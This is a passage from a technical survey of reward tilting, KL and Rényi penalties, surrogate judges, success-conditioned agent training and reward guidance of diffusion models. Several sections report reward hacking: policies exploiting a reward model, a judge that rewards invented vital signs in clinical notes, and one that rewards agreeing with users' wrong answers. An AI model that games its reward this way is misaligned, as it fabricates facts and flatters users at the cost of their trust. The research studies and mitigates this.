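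Zhang and colleagues note that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavy by raising rewards to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping the sign. With a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's rating of the outputs rose and then collapsed as training went on. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off. The pattern was similar when the policy searched directly for token sequences that exploit a reward model. The experiments used the same coefficient for both penalties, and the Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than the KL divergence, so part of the advantage may come from a stronger penalty.

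*Best-of-Tails* (2026) adapts the selection rule to each prompt by estimating how the candidates' scores cluster near the maximum. This estimate depends on a few top candidates, the situation Zhou warns about. The 2026 text of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still describes KL as the most popular penalty for RLHF.

### Choosing which outputs to check

The garbled strings caused damage because nobody had checked them. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which outputs an expert should label before training begins. A cheap judge supplies the reward, and the expert scores a few outputs. The developer uses those scores to correct the judge, then trains against the corrected version. Developers often choose samples from the reference model for labeling, but these rarely include the outputs that the judge overrates.

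Their alternative is *envelope sampling*. For each output, they find the highest probability it could have after tilting by a reward within a set distance of the judge's. They then rescale these maximum probabilities into a distribution and draw outputs for labelling from it. In practice, one can train a model against the uncorrected judge, sample from it, and keep a larger share of its less probable outputs.

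The theory bounds the loss in the true objective by the product of 1/(2β), the corrected judge's error variance on the labelled distribution, and a coverage factor. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability under any possible target and its probability of being selected for labelling. Sampling from the envelope minimizes this factor. In a simplified model with K overrated outputs of total probability ε, sampling from the envelope takes on the order of K log K labels, while sampling from the reference model takes about 1/ε times as many.

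In one experiment, a small model wrote clinical notes from transcripts, and the judge rewarded complete documentation, including vital signs. The researchers corrected the judge's instructions using only eight labelled notes. When those notes came from the reference model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. When they came from the envelope, the share fell to 1.0%. Another language model took the place of the physicians, so the quality ratings miss any problems that model fails to detect.

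A test on trivia questions allowed exact calculation. The model gave the user's wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Tilting by the uncorrected judge at β = 0.25 raised the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the reference model's answers left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 labels from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%.

The guarantee assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's reward, which a developer usually can't verify. The practical sampler also starts from a model trained on the faulty judge. If that training never produces a rare overrated output, the envelope samples will probably miss it too, but a later, stronger optimizer might find it.

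### Tempering the reference model

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, give the reference model an adjustable weight of its own. Their target is proportional to

p(y)^α · exp(r(y)/β),

where α = 1 gives the usual tilt. (This α has nothing to do with the Rényi order.) Raising α above 1 sharpens the reference model, which is equivalent to adding a reward for outputs it already considers probable. This pushes back against rare strings with mistaken rewards. But the comparison is between individual strings, and in a long text every sensible answer is also very improbable.

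Lowering α below 1 can make the target distribution impossible to normalize, even when the reward is constant. Suppose a model stops with probability 0.01 at each step and otherwise chooses between two equally likely tokens. The number of possible texts doubles with each added token, and raising their probabilities to the power α gives the long ones too much total weight. Without a maximum length, the normalizing constant is infinite for any α below about 0.986.

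Wang and colleagues fit α and the reward weight 1/β to 200 examples with known answers. On multiple-choice science questions, they paired the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B, which was right 63.4% of the time, with an artificial reward whose accuracy they could set. The fitted combination generally did better than either the model or the reward alone. When the reward was right less than 40% of the time, its fitted weight was negative, so a higher reward counted against an answer.

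They also pooled four language models on school mathematics problems, with one model writing the candidates and all four scoring them. When Gemma-3-1B wrote the candidates, selecting the top-scoring one raised accuracy from 43.7% to 62.8%, compared with 59.4% for the best version of best-of-N. When the strongest model wrote them, the two methods performed about the same, at 84.3% and 84.5%.

These results show that a few labelled examples can be enough to tell how far to trust a reward that is often wrong. But if a reward is wrong only once in a trillion outputs, 200 examples would almost certainly contain none of its errors, so fitting to them would lead us to trust it fully.

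## When a controller can reach the target

When a model writes a single answer, its token choices determine the whole text. Appending a token has only one possible result, so the Doob transform can always produce the target by changing the model's token probabilities. An agent that runs software or talks to users controls only part of what happens. A server may time out, or a user may leave out an important detail. Tilting the distribution over whole episodes also makes favorable outcomes of these events more likely, but the agent can't produce that change.

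### Choosing actions and choosing luck

Suppose an agent takes action a in situation s, and the environment then produces a new situation s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The h-function averages over everything random in the reference process, including the environment's response:

h(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · h(s′).

In terms of the soft value V = β log h, conditioning gives the action the value

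Q(s, a) = β log E[exp(V(s′)/β)].

The Doob transform also changes the environment's probabilities to p(s′ | s, a) · h(s′)/h(s, a), which the agent cannot do.

A KL-regularized controller has to leave p(s′ | s, a) alone. These probabilities then appear in both the controlled and the reference process and cancel in their ratio, so the KL penalty counts only the agent's own choices. In the control problem that Blumenthal and colleagues set out, controls may depend on the observed state but not on future noise. Because the agent must act before it sees s′, its action has the average value

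Q(s, a) = E[V(s′)].

As with tokens, the agent chooses a with probability proportional to p(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β), and V follows from Q by the soft Bellman equation.

Conditioning gives an action at least as high a value as averaging the same V would, and the two values are equal only if V(s′) is the same for every possible outcome. When V(s′) varies only a little, the difference is roughly its variance divided by 2β. Conditioning therefore adds an uncertainty bonus that grows as β falls.

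For example, let β = 1, and suppose the reference policy chooses actions A and B equally often. A always gives a reward of 1. B gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.9. Control gives A weight exp(1) = 2.72 and B weight exp(0.9) = 2.46. Conditioning gives A the same weight, but it gives B weight 0.3 · exp(3) + 0.7 = 6.73.

| | Chance of choosing B | Chance that B wins | Average reward |
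|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 30% | 0.950 |
| KL-regularized control | 47.5% | 30% | 0.952 |
| Tilted distribution | 71% | 90% | 2.202 |
| The tilted action probabilities, used in the real environment | 71% | 30% | 0.929 |

The tilted distribution has an average reward of 2.2 because B wins 90% of the time there. An agent that copies the distribution's action probabilities wins only 30% of the time when it chooses B, and earns less than the reference policy. At β = 0.1, control chooses B 27% of the time and conditioning chooses it almost always. As β approaches zero, control's choice depends on the average payoffs, 1 for A and 0.9 for B, while conditioning's choice depends on the best possible payoffs, 1 for A and 3 for B.

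The best attainable score, 0.95, is also below β log Z, which is 1.55 here, so by the earlier identity for the objective the best policy remains 0.60 nats from the target. Minimizing KL(q ‖ p_β) over the available policies gives the control policy. Minimizing KL(p_β ‖ q) gives the conditioned action probabilities, because the policy that best imitates a set of episodes takes each action as often as it occurs in them. Korbak and colleagues treated methods based on these two divergences as alternative ways to reach the same target. That holds when the model controls everything, since both divergences can then reach zero, but in a random environment the two minimizations give different policies.

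### Levine's correction

In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), Levine derives both rules. Under conditioning, a single very good outcome can dominate an action's value even if the likely outcomes are terrible. Levine calls this behaviour risk-seeking. He explains that the inference in effect lets the agent change the environment's probabilities, with a penalty for departing from the true ones. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) likewise points out that the inference covers the agent's future observations as well as its actions.

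Levine's remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and optimize only the policy. This is variational inference over a family restricted to processes the agent could produce, and it restores the plain average over s′. He finds the solution somewhat unsatisfying because it is no longer simply conditioning on an observation.

The correction matters for building a better agent, but it may be unwanted when measuring risk in a simulated environment. Unlucky events outside an agent's control are part of how it could cause a rare accident, so a tilted simulation used to study such accidents should include them.

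### Asking for a high return

Some agents condition on outcomes directly. A *Decision Transformer* is a network trained on recorded episodes to predict the next action from the situation and the total reward the episode went on to earn. To get good behaviour, the user asks for a high total.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this fails with a small gambling task. One action always pays 1. A second pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and a third is also a losing gamble. The recorded data contain all three equally often. Among the episodes that earned 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used the second action. An agent that imitates those episodes earns −0.17 on average, however much data it learns from, because they omit the gambles that lost.

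Their main theorem is that an agent of this kind, trained on unlimited data, always achieves a requested outcome if and only if conditioning on that outcome leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. If they are unchanged, the agent reproduces the successful episodes exactly. But the "only if" half is too strong. Suppose a tool returns an easy file or a hard one with equal probability, and the reference agent picks the right command for half of the easy files and a tenth of the hard ones. Five sixths of the successful episodes then involve easy files, so conditioning has changed the environment's probabilities. Yet an agent that copies the successful commands handles every file correctly. It cannot reproduce the mix of files in those episodes, because half of its files will still be hard.

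The experiments used games with random elements. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, the return-conditioned agent won about 60% of its games at best. Increasing its training data twentyfold, to five million frames, did not help. The paper's method, ESPER, won about 80%. In Connect Four against an opponent with a random weakness, ESPER averaged 0.99, where 1 means winning every game. The paper gives two figures for the best return-conditioned result, 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in the results table, but both are lower than ESPER's score.

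ESPER first groups episodes so that an episode's group does not help a second network predict the environment's random responses. It then replaces each episode's return with its group's average and trains an agent to choose actions given that average. Lucky and unlucky runs of the same behaviour therefore get the same label, much as control averages over s′. The method needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and Paster and colleagues warn that its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings. They also note that most earlier benchmarks were deterministic or nearly so, which had hidden the problem.

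### Training on successful runs

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a standard way to train language-model agents, which is to generate many attempts at a task, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. For a single written answer, perfect imitation would give exactly the reference model conditioned on success. When tools or users are involved, imitation copies the actions from successful runs but, as Russo (2026) writes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, "cannot re-create the luck", such as a favorable response from a tool or user.

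Russo proves that if success is pass/fail and is the developer's actual goal, exact imitation still never lowers the success rate, even in a random environment. The new policy multiplies each action's probability by its success rate and rescales. Because the success rate averages over chance outcomes, an action gains probability only if it succeeds more often than the average action in that situation.

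The guarantee also helps explain the gambling example. Suppose each episode passes with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Tilting is the same as conditioning on a pass. By Russo's result, copying the tilted actions cannot lower the average of exp(r/β). In the example, with actions A and B, that average rises from 4.72 to 5.57 while the average reward falls. With a pass/fail reward, the average of exp(r/β) rises only if the pass rate does, so the two cannot move in opposite directions.

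It can occur when developers turn a graded reward into pass/fail by setting a threshold. If a reward of 1 or more counts as success, the imitator chooses B 23% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.98. If only a reward of 3 counts, it always chooses B and averages 0.9. Russo gives a larger example with 100 actions, where one has an average reward of 0.9 and the others 0.5, with rewards that vary widely. Raising the threshold helps at first, because the good action passes more reliably than the others. A very high threshold favours the volatile actions, and the agent then gets a lower average reward than before training.

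With the right success criterion, the usual problem is slow progress. In Russo's example, an agent starts out choosing equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round of imitation raises its overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%. The relative improvement equals the variance of the success rates across actions divided by the square of their mean, so it is tiny when the actions have similar success rates.

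Repeating the procedure converges to the best policy among those that use only actions the initial agent sometimes takes, as Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*. After k rounds in a one-step problem, an action's probability is proportional to its initial probability times its success rate to the power k. Russo's better action would need 148 rounds to reach a probability of 95%. For longer problems in which later rewards count for less, Brun and Sun bound the number of rounds by a power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall and the exponent depends on the problem. These results assume exact updates, whereas a real agent learns from a finite number of runs.

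Judging whole runs by their outcome also wastes good steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* examined 20 runs by hand and found that at most 24% of the steps in failed runs were mistakes. Its method uses a second language model to assess individual steps, so the agent can learn from the good steps in a failed run.

Some agents learn by writing lessons for later sessions. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how chance affects such lessons, using 11 language models and 256 synthetic tasks with two interchangeable tools. Each model wrote a lesson from one run, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool, with the tools' true reliability on record. When the better tool had failed by chance, the lesson led models to choose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% after an irrelevant note. A lucky success of the worse tool had almost no measured effect, though Nakayashiki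 cautions that this does not show it is harmless. The measured harm therefore came mainly from bad luck, rather than from the good luck that would mislead an agent that imitates successes.

### When the starting noise matters

A diffusion sampler generates its own randomness, and a controller can shift the drift at every step, which is all the Doob transform requires once the sampler has drawn its starting noise. A controller that only adds drift cannot change that noise.

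Let x₀ be the starting noise and x₁ the finished picture. The best controller applies the Doob transform separately from each start, which gives

p*(x₀, x₁) = p(x₀, x₁) · exp(r(x₁)/β) / h(x₀, 0).

The target divides by the constant Z instead of h(x₀, 0). Starting points that tend to lead to high-reward pictures have a large h, so dividing by h removes their advantage. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) calls this the *initial value function bias*.

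Prompts have the same role in language models, where each prompt has its own normalizing constant. Developers want to keep the distribution of prompts fixed, because a model shouldn't be trained as if users will ask easier questions. But there is no need to preserve the distribution of an image generator's starting noise, and doing so distorts the images.

A Gaussian example shows the size of the error. Let x₀ and x₁ each have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ, and let the reward be x₁ with β = 1. The target distribution has mean 1. Steering alone gives a mean of 1 − ρ², which is 0.19 when ρ = 0.9. Shifting the mean of the starting noise to ρ adds the missing ρ². If the sampler adds no noise after the start, x₀ completely determines x₁, and KL-regularized steering has no effect.

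*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) derives the corresponding result for a reward of −(x₁ − a)², which favours pictures near a point a. With ρ = 0.9 again and β = 2/3, the exact target moves the mean 75% of the way to a and reduces the variance to 0.25. Steering alone moves the mean 36% of the way and leaves a variance of 0.45.

One solution is to train an additional model that draws the starting noise from a tilted distribution, proportional to p(x₀) · h(x₀, 0). Shin and colleagues' method applies the whole correction to the starting noise and keeps the generator fixed. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead make the finished picture independent of the starting noise.

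### The memoryless schedule

Many samplers can use the same trained network. A sampler can add more fresh noise at each step without changing the distribution of pictures if it also strengthens the part of the drift that follows the score. The extra noise makes the result depend less on where the sampler started.

Suppose the partly finished picture at time t is distributed like (1 − t) times pure noise plus t times a real picture. The *memoryless noise schedule* is then

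σ(t)² = 2(1 − t)/t.

With the memoryless schedule, given the finished picture x₁, the state at time t has mean t · x₁ and variance (1 − t)². At t = 0, neither depends on x₁, so the starting noise is independent of the picture. Therefore h(x₀, 0) equals Z for every x₀, and steering alone reaches the target. In a one-dimensional test by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, fine-tuning produced the right distribution with the memoryless schedule but a distorted one with constant noise.

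The original random sampler for diffusion models, DDPM, already has this property, but the deterministic samplers that many developers now prefer do not. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that a developer can fine-tune with the memoryless schedule and then switch back to a deterministic sampler, because the fine-tuned network keeps the relationship between velocity and score that makes the different samplers equivalent. According to *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), a model trained with a schedule that is not memoryless must use the same schedule to generate pictures.

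The main drawback of the memoryless schedule is that σ(t) is infinite at t = 0. *Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi et al., 2026) uses this schedule but starts slightly after t = 0 in its theoretical analysis. In the Gaussian example with reward x₁, starting at t = 0.01 from the untilted distribution loses only 0.01% of the intended shift. But σ² is 198 there, so a simulation needs very small steps. Starting at t = 0.1 reduces σ² to 18 and loses 1.2% of the shift.

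*Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (2025) proves that multiplying σ² by any constant between 0 and 1 leaves the schedule memoryless. This is exactly true only if the sampler starts at t = 0. In the Gaussian example with a start at t = 0.01, halving σ² loses 1% of the shift, and reducing it to a tenth loses 40%. The paper also uses uneven time steps to improve sample quality and excludes the largest, noisiest gradients from training.

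*Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) still builds on the memoryless schedule, while *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) derives a training loss for arbitrary schedules. Dandapanthula and Boffi write that practitioners use other schedules because the memoryless one is numerically unstable near the start. Using other schedules introduces a bias that makes the pull towards high reward too weak. The usual estimates of h make this pull too strong, so the two errors partly cancel.

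## Where approximate guidance of diffusion models misses the target

With the memoryless schedule, a diffusion sampler steered by ∇log h produces exactly the tilted distribution. But h is an average of exp(r/β) over every image that could emerge from a noisy state, and a typical sampler would need ∇log h a few dozen times per image. Developers therefore use approximations that take less computation, but their errors can be in the same direction at every step and accumulate.

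### One predicted picture, or a few sampled ones

The cheapest substitute scores a single prediction. *Tweedie's formula*, a result from statistics, turns the network's score estimate into the average of all the finished pictures that could follow from x:

x̂ = E_p[X₁ | X_t = x] = x/t + ((1 − t)²/t) ∇log ρ_t(x),

where ρ_t is the density of noisy pictures at time t. The sampler then uses exp(r(x̂)/β) in place of h. *Diffusion posterior sampling* (DPS), which Chung and colleagues introduced in 2023 to reconstruct images from blurred or incomplete measurements, works this way, and many later methods build on it.

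The plug-in estimate instead draws k finished pictures, or particles, from the current state and averages exp(r/β) over them. Each draw requires running the rest of the sampler or calling a second network trained to jump straight to a finished picture, so k is small and often 1.

Both substitutes work well late in the process. If each pixel is an independent Gaussian with variance 1, the variance of its final value given the current state is 0.99 at t = 0.1, 0.5 at t = 0.5 and 0.01 at t = 0.9. Once the possible endpoints are nearly identical, scoring their average or any one of them gives almost the same result as computing h exactly. At high noise, x̂ is a blur of many dissimilar pictures, and a reward model trained on sharp pictures may rate the blur quite differently from any of them. Sampled pictures are sharp, but a small sample will probably miss a rare picture that contributes most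 of h.

With a single draw, the logarithm in ∇log h undoes the exponential, and the guidance is just ∇r/β at the sampled endpoint. For a smooth reward, the average of this over many draws is the gradient of the expected reward, whereas the exact controller follows the gradient of the soft value. Suppose good pictures earn 1 and bad ones 0, β is 0.1, and P is the chance that the current state leads to a good picture. Exact guidance pushes with strength

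∇P · (e¹⁰ − 1) / (1 + P · (e¹⁰ − 1)),

and one-particle guidance with strength 10 · ∇P. At P = 0.5 the one-particle push is five times too strong. At P = 0.0001 it is nearly 700 times too weak.

### Over-optimization with a bell curve

Dandapanthula and Boffi show that the plug-in estimate causes over-optimization even when the reference outputs are Gaussian, the reward is −(x − a)² and every score is exact. Over-optimization can therefore occur without the complicated reward networks that people often blame for it.

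At any point in the run, the endpoint then has a Gaussian distribution with some mean m and variance v. Averaging exp(r/β) over it gives

h ∝ exp(−(m − a)² / (β + 2v)).

One-particle guidance has β in the denominator where the exact formula has β + 2v. Tweedie guidance does too, because v doesn't depend on x here. Both therefore push towards a too strongly, by a factor of 1 + 2v/β. With β = 1 and a reference variance of 1, that factor is 3 at the start, 2 halfway through and 1.02 at t = 0.9. The exact controller pushes more gently early on because later steps can also move the sample towards a.

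In the next table, s² is the variance of the reference outputs, and s²/β is that variance times the reward strength, 1/β. A pull of 1 moves the average output exactly to the reward's peak at a.

| s²/β | Pull, exact | Pull, one particle | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one particle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 67% | 61% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 33% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.21 | 11% | 0.03% |

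Above s²/β ≈ 0.85, the average output lies beyond the peak. The loss of variety is worse, since the remaining variance falls exponentially with reward strength, whereas the exact tilt reduces it only in inverse proportion. A related method, flow map reward guidance, scores the point where the deterministic flow would end. It never overshoots, but when β and the variance are both 1, it leaves only 0.2% of the variance.

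Adding particles helps only slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that using k particles instead of one moves each output by at most a constant times √(log k). The extra draws change the push only through a weighted average of k random deviations, which cannot exceed the largest of them. The largest of k standard Gaussian numbers averages at most √(2 log k), which is 2.0 for eight particles and 5.3 for a million. In one dimension, a change as large as the bound allows might be enough to correct the error. But the constant does not depend on the dimension d, while the distance from the target grows as √d if the outputs are too tightly bunched in all d directions.

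The Gaussian formula also suggests a remedy, *reward damping*, which replaces β at each step by β + 2v. It adds no computation and recovers the exact tilt when the reference distribution is Gaussian with equal variance in all directions. Lowering the reward strength by a constant factor cannot do this, because the correction has to fade as v shrinks. For real images nobody knows v, so the method computes

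v = s²(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²s²)

as if the data were Gaussian, and treats s as a setting to tune.

### Choosing between separate kinds of picture

Approximate guidance can also produce separate clusters of outputs, or modes, in the wrong proportions. Suppose the reference model produces two modes equally often, and the reward is constant within each mode but lower by R in the bad one. The exact tilt gives the good mode probability 1/(1 + exp(−R/β)), which is 99.3% when R/β = 5. Plug-in guidance still produces the good mode only half the time, however many particles it uses, because the reward gradient is zero at every sampled endpoint and so guidance doesn't change the sampling.

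If we run n such samplers and keep the best output, it lands in the good mode with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. In a simulation with R/β = 5, plug-in guidance landed in the good mode 50.2% of the time and best-of-8 did so 99.6% of the time, slightly more often than under the target distribution.

The flat reward is a special case. When Dandapanthula and Boffi used a smooth reward that peaked near the good mode, plug-in guidance did favour that mode. Best-of-n also depends on the good mode being common enough to draw. If only one output in a thousand came from that mode, best-of-8 would draw one 0.8% of the time.

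### Tests on FLUX.1

The same paper tests guidance on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. When the reward was for brightness inside a circular region, one-particle guidance brightened the region by removing the welder described in the prompt. When the reward was for blueness, it washed the orange out of a fox's fur. Damped guidance kept the welder in the first case, and in the second it turned the background blue but left the fox orange.

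These are visual comparisons with four images per setting, and the damped runs also used weaker guidance. With 1/β = 100 and s = 0.1, as in most of the examples, damping cuts the effective strength to 33 at the start and keeps it below 50 until t = 0.91. In four of the six examples, the weakest undamped run had a constant strength of 50, so a lower constant might have worked as well as damping.

Another test has numbers. The prompt asked for a diner with a neon sign, and a vision-language model gave the probability that the sign clearly read "ECLIPSE". The reward was the log-odds of that probability. The averages come from 20 images per method:

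| Guidance | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 88.5% | 90.4% |
| One particle | 62.6% | 84.0% | 90.1% |
| Eight particles | 77.6% | 88.1% | 91.0% |
| Damped | 82.6% | 88.7% | 91.4% |

One-particle guidance lowered the quantity it was supposed to raise. Damping performed best, but its lead over no guidance is within the margin of error, and selection accounts for most of the improvement in every row. For numerical stability, the implementation rescaled each guidance gradient to length one, a step the Gaussian theory does not include.

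### What diffusion posterior sampling gets wrong

*Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling* (Porteous, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the bias of DPS. The formula relies on h being a martingale, meaning that its expected next value under the reference process equals its current value. The substitute g = exp(r(x̂)/β) is not a martingale, so when the sampler moves along ∇log g, its distribution gradually departs from ρ_t · g, the density it is meant to follow. The rate of departure depends on how fast g would change on average under the reference process.

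Adding up those changes along a run gives the run a weight,

ω ∝ exp(∫ (expected relative change in g per unit time) dt).

The *Feynman–Kac formula*, which writes the solutions of certain differential equations as averages over random paths, then gives the bias. If the weights ω are scaled to average 1 over all runs, the target density at a picture x equals the sampler's density there times the average weight of the runs that end at x. DPS therefore produces x too often when that average is below 1 and too rarely when it is above 1.

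Suppose the reward measures how well a picture fits a noisy measurement, with a quadratic penalty for the misfit. The weight ω then grows with the misfit, so DPS over-samples pictures that fit closely and under-samples those that fit less well, as if the measurement were more precise than it is. Porteous and colleagues illustrate this with two clusters of points in the plane, at different distances from the line that the measurement favours. The correct posterior splits evenly between the clusters, but DPS put 99% of its samples in the nearer one and shifted the samples in each cluster towards the line.

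This result differs from the earlier two-mode one, where guidance ignored the better mode because the reward was flat almost everywhere. Here the reward slopes everywhere, so each step pushes towards a closer fit, and the push is too strong for the same reason as with the bell curve.

We can calculate ω from the score network and its derivatives, and weighting the DPS runs by ω recovers the correct posterior. If the weights vary widely, a few runs may dominate the result, a common problem with weighted-particle methods. Another approach, STSL, steers towards states whose possible endpoints vary less, in order to make the weights more equal, but too much steering introduces its own bias.

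DPS as people usually run it is also unstable. The original algorithm divides the guidance by the size of the misfit and does not scale it with the length of the time step. Porteous and colleagues calculate that this amounts to penalizing the misfit with a weight in the thousands or more near the end of sampling, which is close to a hard constraint. Near the constraint, the guidance keeps its size but reverses direction each time the sample crosses the constraint, so the sample jumps from side to side. Shorter steps don't help, because the effective strength of the guidance grows as the step shrinks. In a test on handwritten digits, the last few iterates alternated this way.

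Practitioners often avoid the hopping by switching the guidance off early and letting the reference model finish the picture. This adds a second bias, because it weights each finished picture by an average over the noisy versions of that picture at the moment guidance stopped. Distinctions that appear only late in the process therefore have less influence.

### Why no method can always reach the target

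Porteous and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Gupta and colleagues that posterior sampling is intractable in the worst case, and they note that this remains true with a perfect score network. One-way functions from cryptography, which are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to invert, suggest why. Suppose f is a one-way function, and the left half of each picture encodes a random string s while the right half encodes f(s). Producing such pictures is easy, since one can choose s and compute f(s). But conditioning on a particular right half requires finding a string that f maps to the encoded value, which means inverting f.

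Dandapanthula and Boffi cite proofs that exact tilting is NP-hard even for some simple quadratic rewards, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. One NP-hard problem is to divide n whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Let the reference model assign each number to a group by setting one of n coordinates to +1 or −1 at random, and let the reward be minus the square of the difference between the two sums. If an equal division exists, the tilted distribution at β = 1/n almost always produces one. For n = 100, all the unequal divisions together then have less than a trillionth of the probability. A fast exact sampler would therefore solve the division problem quickly.

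Natural images may not contain anything like these constructions. But a general guarantee for a fast sampler still requires either assumptions about the model or the reward, or a weaker kind of closeness to the target.

### Four repairs

The method of Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform*, called DOIT, never differentiates the reward. It uses the identity

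∇h(x) = E_p[exp(r(X₁)/β) · ∇log p(x′ | x)],

where x′ is the next state and the gradient is with respect to x. The reference step from x to x′ is Gaussian, so its log density is easy to differentiate, and the reward enters only as a number. A flat reward that gives plug-in guidance no push can therefore still guide DOIT.

The guarantee assumes that the desired event has probability at least ρ under the reference model and that the score network is smooth. With M simulated completions per step, the mean squared error in ∇log h falls roughly as M^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many completions. The bound also divides the reference model's error by ρ, so if ρ is 0.001, a total variation error of 0.001 in the reference model makes the bound useless.

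Simulating every completion on Stable Diffusion v1.5 took 40 seconds per image, versus 1.3 seconds without guidance. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a faster version that takes one random step and then predicts the endpoint with Tweedie's formula. This took 1.7 seconds per image. The average score from an aesthetic reward model rose from 6.37 to 6.73 with the fast version and to 6.71 with full simulation. The fast version's predicted endpoints differ only because of the noise in that one step, so they don't reflect the real spread of possible images, and the guarantee doesn't cover them. Both versions also multiplied the correction by 6 in this test, so a good score isn't evidence that either reached the tilted distribution. On standard simulated robot tasks, DOIT averaged 87.6 points, versus 86.1 for the best earlier method that needed no extra training.

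In *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob's Matching*, Chang, Duan and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate h in advance, a method called *Doob's matching*. They start from ordinary regression, in which a network learns h by predicting exp(r/β) from noisy pictures with the least squared error. But guidance needs the gradient of log h, and an accurate estimate of a function can have a poor gradient. For instance, sin(nx)/n is nearly zero when n is large, yet its slope still swings between −1 and 1. They therefore add a penalty on steep gradients to the training loss. This penalty must shrink as the data grow so that it does not flatten the estimate of h.

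Chang and colleagues' theory assumes bounded data and a weight exp(r/β) that stays above some positive minimum, which rules out hard conditioning. The number of samples that guarantees an error of order ε grows as ε^(−3(d+8)), where d is the dimension of the data. For two-dimensional data and ε = 0.1, that is about 10³⁰, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the data lie in a flat subspace of lower dimension, that dimension replaces d. The method works much better in practice than this bound suggests. Chang and colleagues report that it came closer to the tilted distribution than competing methods in a reward-guided test, and that it beat a DPS baseline at deblurring images and filling in missing regions. The reward-guided test is more relevant here because it measures distance from the target.

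If the reference model almost never produces a good output, a guidance network trained on its samples has few good examples to learn from. *DOHF* (Guo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the model in rounds. Each round estimates ∇log h from the current model's samples, trains the model to include that correction, and uses the updated model to generate samples for the next round. In a two-dimensional test, 1% of the data belonged to a minority mode, and the reward was the probability that a point came from that mode. Guidance learned only from the original model's samples raised the minority share from 1.1% to 14.9% after 2,000 updates, while DOHF reached 100% after 200 updates.

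In the two-mode test, ending with only the minority mode is correct, because multiplying the original density by the reward removes the other mode. But each round tilts the current model, so k complete rounds with the weight exp(r/β) amount to one tilt with the smaller coefficient β/k. This effect is hard to see in the two-mode test because the reward is close to 1 throughout the minority mode, so further rounds change almost nothing. It may have appeared in a harder test on 12-by-12 tables of birth and death months for 82 descendants of Queen Victoria, where the reward was higher for tables with the correct row and column totals. With the usual updating scheme, the model collapsed to nearly identical tables. Guo and colleagues avoided this by drawing the samples from the original model in every round, and the average error in the totals still fell from 0.80 to 0.21 standard deviations.

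DOHF raised the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on an automatic test of whether pictures match their prompts from 41% to 63%. A measure of variety among pictures for the same prompt fell from 0.67 to 0.52. The exact tilt would also reduce variety, so we can't tell from this drop alone how much of it comes from bias.

Slow annealing avoids estimating h. At each noise level, it targets the density proportional to ρ_t(x) · exp(r(x)/β), which has a known gradient because the reward is applied directly to the noisy picture. The sampler uses *Langevin dynamics*, which moves uphill in log density while adding noise and has this density as its long-run distribution. It lowers the noise level slowly enough that the samples stay close to this density as it changes. As the noise level goes to zero, the density becomes the tilted distribution.

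The difficulty is that a Langevin sampler rarely moves between two modes once they have separated, and Porteous and colleagues note that its convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Parulekar and colleagues prove that annealed Langevin dynamics can quickly get close to the target in Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between the gradients of two log densities. But this divergence barely depends on the proportions of well-separated modes, because an even split and a 99-to-1 split have almost the same gradients wherever either distribution puts much probability. Annealing can therefore produce pictures that are each plausible and consistent with the measurement, but in the wrong proportions.

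### When only a high reward is wanted

A developer who wants one good picture may not care whether the sampler follows the tilted distribution, and may even welcome over-optimization if the reward is reliable. For the bell curve with variance 1, β = 1 and a reward peak two units from the mean, one-particle guidance gets an average reward of −0.16, compared with −0.78 for the exact tilt.

However, it diverges further from the reference model than that reward requires. Its outputs have a KL divergence of 2.9 nats from the reference model, while an exact tilt with β = 0.25 would reach the same average reward at 2.2 nats. The extra divergence may take the outputs to where the reward model is less accurate.

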